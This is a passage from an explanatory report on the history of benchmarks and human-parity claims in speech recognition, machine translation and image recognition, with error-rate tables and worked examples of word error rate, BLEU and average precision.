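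All words count equally, so missing "not" raises the error rate no more than missing "a". NIST treats hesitations such as "uh" as optional, so Xiong, Droppo and colleagues deleted them from their system's output before scoring (*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, 2016). NIST measured an error rate of 10.3% even for the human-written closed captions in one collection of news broadcasts.

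### Why the tests kept getting harder

NIST scored the systems in the speech program that DARPA had started in 1986, using new recordings in each round. NIST's *Speech to Text*, a chart that begins in 1988, shows how the tasks changed. The groups started with recordings of people reading sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, which later grew to 5,000 and then 20,000 words. NIST also introduced noisy recordings, different microphones, news broadcasts and conversations.

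*Performance vs. Perplexity*, from the ISIP speech research group at Mississippi State University, gives rough error rates for these tasks around 2000. Perplexity measures how hard it is to guess the next word. A perplexity of 60 means guessing is about as hard as picking from 60 equally likely words.

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 11 | 11 | About 0% |
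| Resource Management (read commands) | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Air travel queries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| *Wall Street Journal* (read aloud) | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Broadcast news | Over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversation | Over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

Recognizers made twice as many errors on conversations as on newspaper text, even though the words in conversations were easier to predict. The difficulty was therefore mostly in the sound. People in conversation slur words, hesitate and correct themselves halfway through a sentence.

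NIST moved to harder tasks as the easier ones neared saturation, but it didn't wait for every task to be solved. Telephone tests were already under way when the best broadcast system still had an error rate above 10%, and ISIP considered only rates below 10% acceptable. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% a year earlier.

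The last long series of tests ran from 2002 to 2009. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the tests covered broadcasts and telephone calls through 2004, and only meetings from 2005 on.

These changes make the overall record hard to interpret, and no single series runs from the 1980s to the present. The error rate on each task fell, but groups then moved to a task with a higher rate, so a chart of each year's newest task would show little progress.

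### Hidden Markov models and what networks replaced

For most of this period, nearly all leading recognizers used hidden Markov models. Baker, Deng and colleagues, in *Historical Development and Future Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding*, a report from workshops in 2006 and 2007, date their introduction to the early 1970s and note that they still dominated the field more than 30 years later. A typical recognizer worked like this:

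1. It cut the recording into short overlapping slices, with a new one every hundredth of a second, and described each slice with a few dozen numbers, such as the energy at different pitches.
2. It represented each speech sound as a chain of states, often three, for the beginning, middle and end of the sound. At every slice, the model could stay in the same state or move to the next, so one chain could fit both fast and slow speech.
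3. For each state, it calculated how likely that state was to produce the numbers in the slice. It did this with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves fitted to training recordings.
4. A language model estimated the probability of each word from the few words before it.
5. The recognizer searched for the words that best fitted both the sound and the language model.

The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the sound, and the recognizer has to infer which state produced it. In symbols, it looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

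P(sound | W) × P(W)

where the acoustic model supplies the first term and the language model supplies the second. "Two" and "to" sound alike, for example, so only the language model can favor "two" before "dogs".

Deep networks first replaced the Gaussian mixtures in step 3. A network takes a whole window of slices as input and gives a probability for every state, and the rest of the recognizer can stay the same. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes networks built at IBM that still had one output for each of the 32,000 states of a hidden Markov model.

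Neural networks later did much of the language modeling as well. In one Microsoft experiment by Xiong and colleagues, neural language models cut the error rate from 8.6% to 6.6% with the same acoustic model.

### The Switchboard record

Switchboard, begun in the 1990s, is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. NIST often paired it with CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. The table gives the best results. The 1997 figures come from ISIP, and Microsoft's 2017 figure comes from *Automatic speech recognition*, a page by the transcription company Sonix.

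| Date | System | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 1997 | Best scores among six groups | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | Not given |

The 1997 figure comes from a later set of Switchboard calls than the others, so the comparison is approximate. ISIP described the improvement up to 1997 as slow but considerable. It put the error rate for conversation at roughly 30% by about 2000. Error rates fell more gradually over the next decade, and by the mid-2000s some researchers thought they were leveling off well above the human rate.

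Progress sped up around 2011, shortly before a similar change in image recognition. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, credit Frank Seide and colleagues with showing that deep networks significantly outperformed Gaussian mixtures on telephone speech. Saon and colleagues recall that the Switchboard error rate was 14% "just a few years" before 2017, and then fell to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8%. The error rate took perhaps 15 years to fall 60%, from 35.1% to 14%, and only a few more to fall another 61%, to IBM's 5.5%.

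The first deep networks account for only part of this. Xiong and colleagues compared network designs on the same data, before adding other improvements. An ordinary deep network had an error rate of 13.4% on Switchboard and 21.9% on CallHome, while a newer 22-layer design had rates of 10.4% and 16.9%. Their final system combined the output of several networks, the best of which had an error rate of 6.4% on its own.

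Both companies used the NIST test from 2000, which researchers had been using for years. Saon and colleagues worried that they might have fitted their system to it, so they also tried four test sets that had been out of use for over a decade. A series of improvements to one network cut its errors by 10% on Switchboard and by 8% to 12% on the older sets. The gains were therefore real, but the improved network still did worse on the older sets, with word error rates of 9.6% to 10.7% compared with 7.2% on Switchboard.

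### Claims of human parity

Microsoft's 5.8% error rate became famous because the human error rate on the same recordings was 5.9%. Xiong and colleagues measured the human rate by including the recordings in the weekly work of a commercial transcription company, without telling the transcribers it was a test. One person transcribed each segment and another corrected it. On CallHome, the error rate was 11.3% for the transcribers and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

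The lead on Switchboard amounted to about 21 words out of 21,400, and Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically significant difference on either set. "Parity" is therefore a fair description of the result, as long as the human figure is right. Most other estimates were lower, though one for quick transcription was higher:

| Human estimate | Method | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-cited figure | Personal communication, with no published data | 4% | Not given |
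| Linguistic Data Consortium, careful | Disagreement between careful transcribers on a 2003 test | 4.1–4.5% | Not given |
| Linguistic Data Consortium, quick | The same for quick transcription | 9.6% | Not given |
| Microsoft | Ordinary commercial work with one correction pass | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM | Best of three selected transcribers, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and had studied the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each listened to the recordings several times, and a senior colleague then checked the work. They could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's transcribers, like Microsoft's recognizer, got isolated segments. Hearing the whole conversation probably helped most on CallHome, where friends mention people and events without explaining them. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared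 with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

IBM reported the error rate of the transcriber who did best on the test itself, which slightly favors the humans. Choosing another transcriber would hardly change the conclusion that machines had roughly matched careful professionals on calls between strangers (Switchboard) but not on calls between friends (CallHome). After their transcripts were checked, the three transcribers had error rates of 5.1% to 5.6% on Switchboard, close to the 5.5% of IBM's machine. On CallHome, their error rates were 6.8% to 7.8%, far below the machine's 10.3%.

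Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this had helped their system. Its average error rate was 5.9% for those 36 speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had no such training, had nearly the same gap, at 6.0% and 7.7%. The new speakers were probably just harder to understand, though four people are too few to be sure.

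The machine's mistakes also looked human. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which was the human one. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not clearly better than guessing. One notable difference was that the machine often confused "uh", which people say when they want to continue speaking, with "uh-huh", which they say to encourage the other person to continue.

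### Accents, noise and distant microphones

The parity tests used telephone calls with each side on a separate channel. This avoids much of what makes everyday speech difficult to transcribe, such as people talking over one another across a room. Even on CallHome, Microsoft's system assumed that each side had only one speaker. When a second person joined in on two of the calls, the error rates for the second speakers were 37.5% and 64.7%.

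Earlier systems had performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions. Around 2000, ISIP put error rates in actual use at two to four times those in evaluations. Baker and colleagues wrote that performance could drop significantly when the audio differed even slightly from the training recordings, and listed foreign accents, background noise and distant microphones among the causes.

*Effect of speech-intrinsic variations on human and automatic recognition of spoken phonemes* measured the gap between human and machine recognition of individual speech sounds. To match human listeners, a recognizer needed speech that was 15 decibels stronger relative to the noise, or about 30 times the power. The researchers also rebuilt the speech from the numbers the recognizer used and played it to people, who then needed an extra 10 decibels. Most of the gap therefore came from information the recognizer discarded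 in its first step.

Deep networks narrowed such gaps, but the Switchboard results can't show by how much. The essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* argues that a recognizer should also handle accents, noise, echoes, compressed audio and speakers of different ages before anyone claims human-level performance. NIST ran a new series of tests on difficult acoustic conditions in 2017, 2019 and 2020, according to LDC's *NIST Evaluations*.

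### Roger Moore's forecasts

The British speech researcher Roger Moore made two forecasts useful to compare with this record. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (2003), he asked how much training data a recognizer would need to stop making errors. He used experiments in which Lori Lamel and colleagues had trained broadcast news recognizers on different amounts of speech.

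In one series, increasing the data from 8 to 140 hours cut the error rate from 26.4% to 21.0%, or about 4.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase. At the same rate, removing the remaining 21 points would take nearly five more tenfold increases, or about 10 million hours of speech. Estimates from other series were lower, down to 600,000 hours. Moore estimated that an 80-year-old has heard about 150,000 hours of speech, so these totals equal roughly 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening.

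Extending a straight line this far is risky. In another of the series, the first few hours of data helped far more than later hours, so the line was already bending. But Moore mainly argued that more data alone would not be enough, and that researchers needed methods that learned more from the data they had.

Moore returned to the subject in a January 2012 talk in Oxford. Grace reports that he thought error rates on conversational speech were approaching a plateau of 20% to 50%. Within about five years, the best systems had error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, well below the range he had forecast.

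The earlier argument held up better. IBM's 2017 system learned from about 2,000 hours of speech, a 300th of Moore's lowest estimate of the amount needed to reach a zero error rate, so most of the improvement came from new methods. More data still helped modestly. When Xiong and colleagues increased the training data for one network from 300 to 2,000 hours, its error rate fell from 10.0% to 8.6% on Switchboard and from 19.2% to 14.8% on CallHome.

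In *Spoken Language Processing* (2014), Moore credited deep networks with recent gains but still saw a clear need for significant improvement. A few months later, on a slide in *Beyond Siri* (2015), he called speech recognition "effectively a solved problem" and said the open challenge was working out what people mean.

Developers have since reached the amounts of data in his first forecast. According to Sonix, OpenAI trained its Whisper recognizer, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio. Whisper still makes errors, though it isn't a clean test of the forecast because it covers nearly 100 languages rather than just English news.

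Other experts were also too pessimistic about methods. Moore and a colleague surveyed attendees at a speech conference every six years, and Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, report the median forecasts:

| Survey | Machine equals the average human transcriber | Most recognizers abandon hidden Markov models | Share answering "never" on hidden Markov models |
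|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2020 | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2003 | 2030 | 2040 | 41% |
| 2009 | 2035 | 2033 | 29% |
| 2015 | 2030 | 2025 | 9% |
| 2021 | 2030 | 2025 | 0% |

Over the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, the expected date for matching human transcribers slipped by 15 years. The 1997 answers were so negative that the attendees agreed not to publish them, fearing the effect on funding agencies. In 2021 the median forecast still put parity nine years away, despite claims in 2016 and 2017 that systems had reached it. Only 21 people answered that survey, but their caution is consistent with the difference between matching transcribers on Switchboard and matching them in all settings.

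### Error rates by 2026

Researchers now often use LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. According to *wer are we*, a public list of records, the best error rate on LibriSpeech's clean recordings fell only from 2.0% in November 2019 to 1.8% in June 2021. On the harder recordings, it fell from 4.1% to 2.9%.

In April 2026, Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* reported error rates of 1.5% to 2% for modern systems on the clean set. Mistakes in the reference transcripts may account for much of the remaining error, so the set is close to saturation. Newer benchmarks use noisy recordings, several speakers at once and many languages, which leave more room to tell systems apart.

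## Machine translation judged by people and by automatic scores

Most sentences have many good translations, so machine translation has no equivalent of the word error rate in speech recognition, where each recording has one correct transcript. No single series of results covers the field's history, because contest organizers kept changing the texts, the languages and the way they judged translations. The available comparisons point to moderate gains from 2007 to 2012 and a rapid switch to neural networks between 2014 and 2016. In 2025, raters scored at least one machine translation system above professional translators for nine of 15 language pairs, but such ratings depend heavily on who the raters are and how much of the text they see.

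### Georgetown, ALPAC and the DARPA tests

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organizers had chosen sentences that fitted them. The demonstration therefore gave almost no evidence of how well a machine could translate ordinary text, but it helped attract a decade of US government funding.

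That funding largely ended after the 1966 report by John Pierce's committee, ALPAC, which judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The report also included an early experiment in measuring quality. Readers rated how intelligible each translated sentence was, and then how much new information they found in the original, which indicated how much the translation had left out. Later evaluations kept this distinction between how well a translation reads (fluency) and how much of the original meaning it preserves (adequacy).

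Most systems of the next few decades were rule-based. Linguists wrote a dictionary and a grammar, and the program used them to analyze a sentence, convert its structure and produce the translation. For example, in the German "Ich habe den Hund gesehen" (literally "I have the dog seen"), one rule links "gesehen" to "habe", and another moves "seen" next to "have" in the English. Such systems were predictable, but words with several meanings needed more and more special rules, which could conflict.

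Around 1990, IBM researchers tried training a statistical system on existing translations. The system, Candide, used Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both French and English. Like the speech recognizers of the time, it combined two probabilities: how well a candidate English sentence matched the French, and how likely that sentence was as English.

DARPA compared the two approaches from 1992 to 1994. English speakers rated fluency, compared the output with professional translations to rate adequacy, and answered comprehension questions about the texts. The DARPA-funded groups worked on different languages, so differences in their scores partly reflected each language's difficulty. French allowed a fairer comparison because both Candide and the commercial rule-based system Systran translated it. In the early rounds, Candide's English was more fluent than Systran's, but Systran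 preserved more of the meaning.

### How BLEU works and where it fails

Human judging was too slow for researchers who wanted to test every small change to a system. In 2001 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, an automatic score based on word sequences that the output shares with human reference translations. Its usual form is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A repeated sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. BP is a penalty for short output, which stops a system from scoring well by printing only a few safe words. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise

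BP = e^(1 − r/c)

where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning".

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will meet on Monday morning | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.87 | 52 |
| the committee will not meet again on Monday morning | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 60 |
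| on Monday morning the panel reconvenes | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0.72 | 0 |

The second output scores highest even though it reverses the meaning, while the third is a good translation but scores zero. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set, and sometimes use several references, so these scoring errors partly cancel out.

Some errors in automatic scores don't average out because they consistently favor one kind of system. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that BLEU rated Systran, a rule-based system, much lower relative to statistical systems than human judges did. Statistical systems learned typical wordings from human translations, and their builders often adjusted them to raise BLEU, so their output tended to match the reference's wording more closely. A rule-based system could choose different words that were just as good.

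BLEU is also poor at separating similar systems, and small gains in BLEU often don't match human preferences. Other automatic metrics have the same problem. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) cites a 2019 finding that metrics agree much less with human judges when the comparison includes only the best systems, which are the ones that set records.

### The NIST and WMT contests

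Most of the later evidence comes from two series of contests. According to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), NIST ran its open evaluations from 2001 to 2009, focusing on translation from Arabic and Chinese into English. WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference in 2016, has held a contest every year, at first mainly for European languages.

Phrase-based statistical systems dominated both series for years. They split a sentence into short chunks, looked up possible translations of each chunk in a huge table learned from existing translations, and searched for the most probable combination and order. A chunk could be any sequence of words, such as "in spite of", so the systems could translate common expressions as a unit. But they chose the translation of each chunk with little information about distant words, and often misplaced or dropped a German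 verb at the end of a long sentence.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) describes the main changes in how people judged translations at WMT. Judges first rated fluency and adequacy on five-point scales, and from 2007 they ranked five translations from best to worst. Later they gave each translation a direct score, and in 2021 WMT introduced a method in which experts mark and classify individual errors.

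The rankings identified each year's winner but couldn't show whether that winner was better than the previous year's. They were also noisy. In *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) noted that judges were not very consistent even when they only had to choose the better of two translations.

### Comparing the winners of 2007 and 2012

In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) had online workers score translations from the best WMT systems of 2007 and 2012 on a scale from 0 to 100, for seven language pairs. Workers saw one translation at a time. They judged adequacy by comparing the translation with a human reference, and fluency from the translation alone.

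The researchers included some deliberately damaged translations, such as ones with a phrase deleted, to catch careless workers. They discarded the scores of anyone who didn't reliably rate these below the undamaged versions. Only 283 of the 542 workers who rated adequacy passed.

The 2012 test might have been harder than the 2007 one, so the researchers also ran a single current system on both. Its average adequacy score was 65.0 on the 2007 test and 56.7 on the 2012 test, a difference of 8.3 points. The winners' average adequacy score rose from 54.0 in 2007 to 56.0 in 2012. Adding this 2.0-point rise to the 8.3-point difference in difficulty gives an estimated gain of 10.3 points in five years. The same calculation for fluency gives 10.4 points.

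| Language pair | Change in winners' adequacy | Allowance for harder test | Estimated gain | Change in winners' BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | +5.7 | 14.9 | 20.6 | −2.7 |
| German to English | +3.3 | 11.0 | 14.3 | +2.7 |
| English to Spanish | +4.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 | +6.2 |
| Spanish to English | −3.3 | 11.1 | 7.8 | −1.6 |
| French to English | −1.2 | 8.7 | 7.5 | +2.9 |
| English to French | +5.1 | 2.3 | 7.4 | +4.6 |
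| English to German | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | +2.6 |

The Czech figures show that comparing BLEU scores from different tests can be misleading. The winners' BLEU scores declined between 2007 and 2012, even though the 2012 test was harder and human judges gave its winner higher scores than the 2007 winner.

The average gain of 10 points is uncertain because four fifths of the adequacy gain comes from the allowance for difficulty. That allowance depends on a single system, which had a Czech-to-English BLEU score of 52.3 on the 2007 test and 25.0 on the 2012 test. It may have scored higher on the 2007 test because its training data included text from that test, which had been public for years. If so, the allowance is too large and the true gain is smaller. Translation fairly clearly improved, but the gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

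### The switch to neural networks

A neural translation system uses a single network to convert the source sentence into lists of numbers and then produce the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it takes account of the whole source sentence and everything it has written so far, so it can handle distant words much better than a phrase table can. The first strong systems, in 2014, compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length list, which worked badly for long sentences. Attention, introduced later that year, let the network draw on different source words at each step. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relied on attention throughout. Neural output is usually fluent even when it is wrong, which can make mistakes harder to notice.

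In 2014 a neural system built at Google scored 34.8 BLEU on WMT's English-to-French test, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system. In 2016, human judges at WMT compared systems that used only the contest's training data, and rated the University of Edinburgh's neural systems best or tied for best in seven of the eight translation directions Edinburgh entered.

Google replaced its phrase-based service in stages from September 2016. It reported that the new system reduced translation errors by 60% on average across several major language pairs. Raters compared the outputs on isolated, simple sentences, so the figure probably overstates the improvement on ordinary documents.

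An independent comparison found a smaller but still large gain. In 2016 Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues had professional translators correct machine translations of English talks into German. The neural translations needed about a quarter fewer corrections than those from the best phrase-based system and had about half as many word-order errors.

Progress after the switch is harder to track because the best system wasn't always entered. *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) used the same set of grammatical and vocabulary tests for three years. The best system's accuracy rose by 6.4% from 2018 to 2019 and then did not rise significantly. But the 2019 leader was missing in 2020, and the five systems resubmitted in new versions all improved, by 2.4% to 8.5%. The apparent plateau was therefore at least partly due to changes in which systems were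 entered.

### The 2018 parity claim

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. As in its earlier claim about speech, parity meant no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. The test came from WMT 2017, and bilingual crowd workers compared translations with the Chinese source one sentence at a time.

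Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators. When judging adequacy, the translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole documents. They also found the human versions more fluent, especially in whole documents. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or product two different names, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency.

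Antonio Toral and colleagues found two more problems. First, about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the wording of the original, so it is easier to translate back. On text first written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine translations. Second, professional translators saw a bigger gap between human and machine than non-experts did.

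Microsoft's result was valid for the test it used, but it didn't show that the system could replace a translator working on real Chinese documents. The same doubts applied to WMT's judging. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators who could see the full document marked errors in output from the 2020 contest. Their ranking differed sharply from the official one and put human translations clearly ahead of machine output. Most automatic metrics agreed with the experts' ranking better than WMT's original human scores did.

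### WMT in 2025

WMT now uses texts first written in the source language and shows raters whole documents or long passages. The raters mark errors and then score each passage from 0 to 100. Even under these stricter conditions, human translations have been losing their lead. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) put them in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) put them there for only six of 15, although the organizers had deliberately chosen harder texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs that people judged.

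The human translators were professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that the translations may not have been edited as much as published or legally certified ones. Different raters' scores for the same passages also had a correlation of only 0.23 for English to Chinese, compared with 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic.

For English to Serbian, a researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 documents, partly because some official raters had penalized whole passages for using the Latin alphabet. Gemini still did clearly better than the human translator on errors, but the human version had slightly more passages that the researcher considered exceptionally idiomatic.

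Raters can also miss most errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT assessors had marked only 21% of the errors that highly skilled professional translators found, while the professionals found 90% of the errors the assessors had marked. Human and machine translations that tied at WMT could therefore still differ in ways an expert would notice.

The automatic rankings were much less reliable. They combined modern metrics, mostly neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and placed the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair. Human raters often placed it well below the leaders. For Egyptian Arabic, it scored 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translator. Many systems had written standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that is easy to miss with metrics that don't account for the target language. The developers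 had also trained Shy-hunyuan-MT to score well on metrics closely related to two of those used in the ranking, which probably inflated its position.

Results for less widely used languages can be far worse. For Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya, the best system scored only 9.8 and the human translation scored 9.6.

### WMT in 2026

In 2025, WMT used automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge. For 2026, it planned to have people judge every system except obviously bad ones.

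*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated rankings from the published human scores for 16 language pairs. Translations that people had written from scratch ranked first among 44 entries. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked second when every document had equal weight, but eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every passage had equal weight.

This doesn't mean that machines got worse in 2026. Human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs, and three of those were English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where humans had also come first in 2025. Entries were judged on partly different texts, so the overall ranking is only approximate.

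Automatic metrics still ranked the best translations differently than people did. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that gave corrected machine output an average rank of 1.3 and translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3, possibly because it ranked translations higher when they stayed close to the structure of the source.

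Kanojia and colleagues had a similar problem when they used metrics to choose among translations by seven families of models. Google's TranslateGemma had the best average score on MetricX, a leading metric, but people gave its selected translations an average of 54, compared with 81 for those selected from Gemini. An earlier version of the selection method, which combined two metrics, chose text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents. It chose Russian for 51 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh.

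## Image recognition contests from PASCAL VOC to ImageNet and COCO

In the ImageNet contest, programs name an object in a photograph. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017. Locating every object in a photograph is harder, and progress on it was slow until late 2013. Image contests avoid the main problem with translation scores because people label the photographs in advance and software checks every answer against the labels. But the labels contain mistakes, which matter more as error rates fall. The well-known claim that machines overtook humans in 2015 depends on how well one person labeled 1,500 images.

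### Scoring a guess and scoring a box

Image contests have three main tasks. In classification, a program decides which kinds of object a picture contains. In detection, it also draws a box around each object. In segmentation, it assigns every pixel to a kind of object or to the background. Classification is enough for sorting holiday photos, but a robot that picks up cups needs segmentation to find their outlines.

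ImageNet's classification score is the top-5 error. Each image has only one label, because labeling everything in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, and a picture labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. Programs therefore get five guesses per image, and an image counts as an error only if none matches the label. Random guessing among the contest's 1,000 categories would give an error rate of 99.5%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that counting only the first guess ranked the entries in the same order.

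Detection also needs a rule for how accurate a box must be. The usual measure of overlap is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a dog fills a box 100 pixels square. A predicted box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right shares 8,000 pixels with the true box, out of 12,000 covered, so the overlap is 67%. If it is 40 pixels too far, the overlap is 43%. With the usual threshold of 50%, the first box counts as correct and the second as a false alarm.

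Average precision rewards a detector for finding all the objects and for raising few false alarms. The program gives a confidence for every box, and the scoring software goes through the boxes from the most confident to the least. Suppose the test photographs contain four dogs and a program draws five boxes:

| Box, by confidence | Overlap with a dog | Result | Share correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
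| 1 | 92% | Correct | 1/1 |
| 2 | 43% | False alarm | 1/2 |
| 3 | 67% | Correct | 2/3 |
| 4 | 70%, but with the same dog as box 1 | False alarm | 2/4 |
| 5 | 82% | Correct | 3/5 |

The share of boxes that are correct so far is called the precision. Average precision takes the precision at each newly found dog, counts zero for any dog the program never finds, and averages over all the dogs:

(1 + 2/3 + 3/5 + 0) / 4 = 57%

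Contests then average this score over all the kinds of object. The program in the example would have scored higher if it had been less confident about its false alarms, because they would have come later in the list.

### PASCAL VOC and the slowdown in detection

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes contest (VOC) ran every year from 2005 to 2012 and grew from four object classes to 20 (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*). From 2008 the organizers kept the test labels secret, partly because they had seen some evidence that people had tuned their systems on the 2007 test.

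At first the organizers replaced all the photographs each year, which made it hard to compare scores across years. From 2009 they added new photographs to the old ones, and entrants submitted answers for both. This let Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, score every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test images. Grace also reproduces charts of the best scores on the 2008 images. The test images stayed the same in these comparisons, but the number of labeled images available for building systems grew by 64% between 2009 and 2012.

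The best classification scores rose for all 20 kinds of object over those years, though not in every year. Detection improved less consistently. In 2012 the winning classification system had a mean average precision of 82%, while the winning detector had 41% and scored only 17% on chairs.

Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed the deformable part model, the standard detector of these years. It divides the picture into small cells and records the directions of the edges in each one. It then slides a coarse template of the whole object across the picture, along with finer templates for the object's parts. A bicycle model might have a part for each wheel. The parts can shift from their usual positions, with a penalty that grows with the distance, so the model can allow for slight differences in shape and angle. The score for each location is the sum of the template match scores minus the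 penalties.

Felzenszwalb's teams were joint winners in 2008 and 2009 and released their code, which many later entries built on. Everingham and colleagues worried that the contest encouraged this, since the safest strategy was to improve slightly on the previous year's winner. A new idea that didn't immediately beat a well-tuned older method might never get the time it needed.

Detection gains slowed around 2011, and Grace's charts show the best scores falling for some kinds of object. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) attributes the small gains from 2010 to 2012 to combinations of existing systems and minor variations on successful methods. The VOC 2010 test scores that Eckersley and Nasser collected in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* rose only from 36.8% in 2010 to 40.4% in 2013.

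Some observers saw the slowdown as part of a general pattern. In a 2012 paper that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that software for narrow vision and language tasks tended to level off well below human ability, after which further gains were extremely slow. This was a fair description of detection at the time, but it was out of date for classification within months.

### The ImageNet winners

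The ImageNet contest was far larger than PASCAL, with 1,000 categories (about 120 of them dog breeds) and roughly 1.2 million training images. The organizers released the 2010 test labels after that year's contest but kept those for later years secret. Some categories changed in 2011 and 2012, but the classification data then stayed the same through at least 2014.

The table's results through 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover winners that used only the contest's own training data. Results for later winners are from Eckersley and Nasser. The last column compares each winner with the previous one.

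| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 28% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 25% |

AlexNet's gain of 9.3 percentage points was the largest, but GoogLeNet and ResNet each removed a larger share of the remaining errors. Over the period, the error rate halved about every two years. Chance had little effect on these figures because the test had 100,000 images. GoogLeNet's score, for example, has a margin of error of about 0.3 points at 99.9% confidence.

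The first three ImageNet contests attracted 21 teams in total, while 24 entered in 2013 and 36 in 2014. AlexNet's success drew in many of these later teams, so some of the progress after 2012 probably came from having more people working on the problem.

### What AlexNet did

Most earlier entries relied on hand-designed image features. One popular feature, SIFT, records the directions of the edges in a small patch of the image. A program summarized many such patches as one long list of numbers, and a fairly simple classifier learned which lists went with which labels.

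AlexNet, a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, learned its features directly from the pixels. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a small window of the picture, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the layer detects the same small patterns everywhere. The patterns in the first layer are mostly edges and color contrasts. Later layers combine them into larger ones, such as textures, text or faces.

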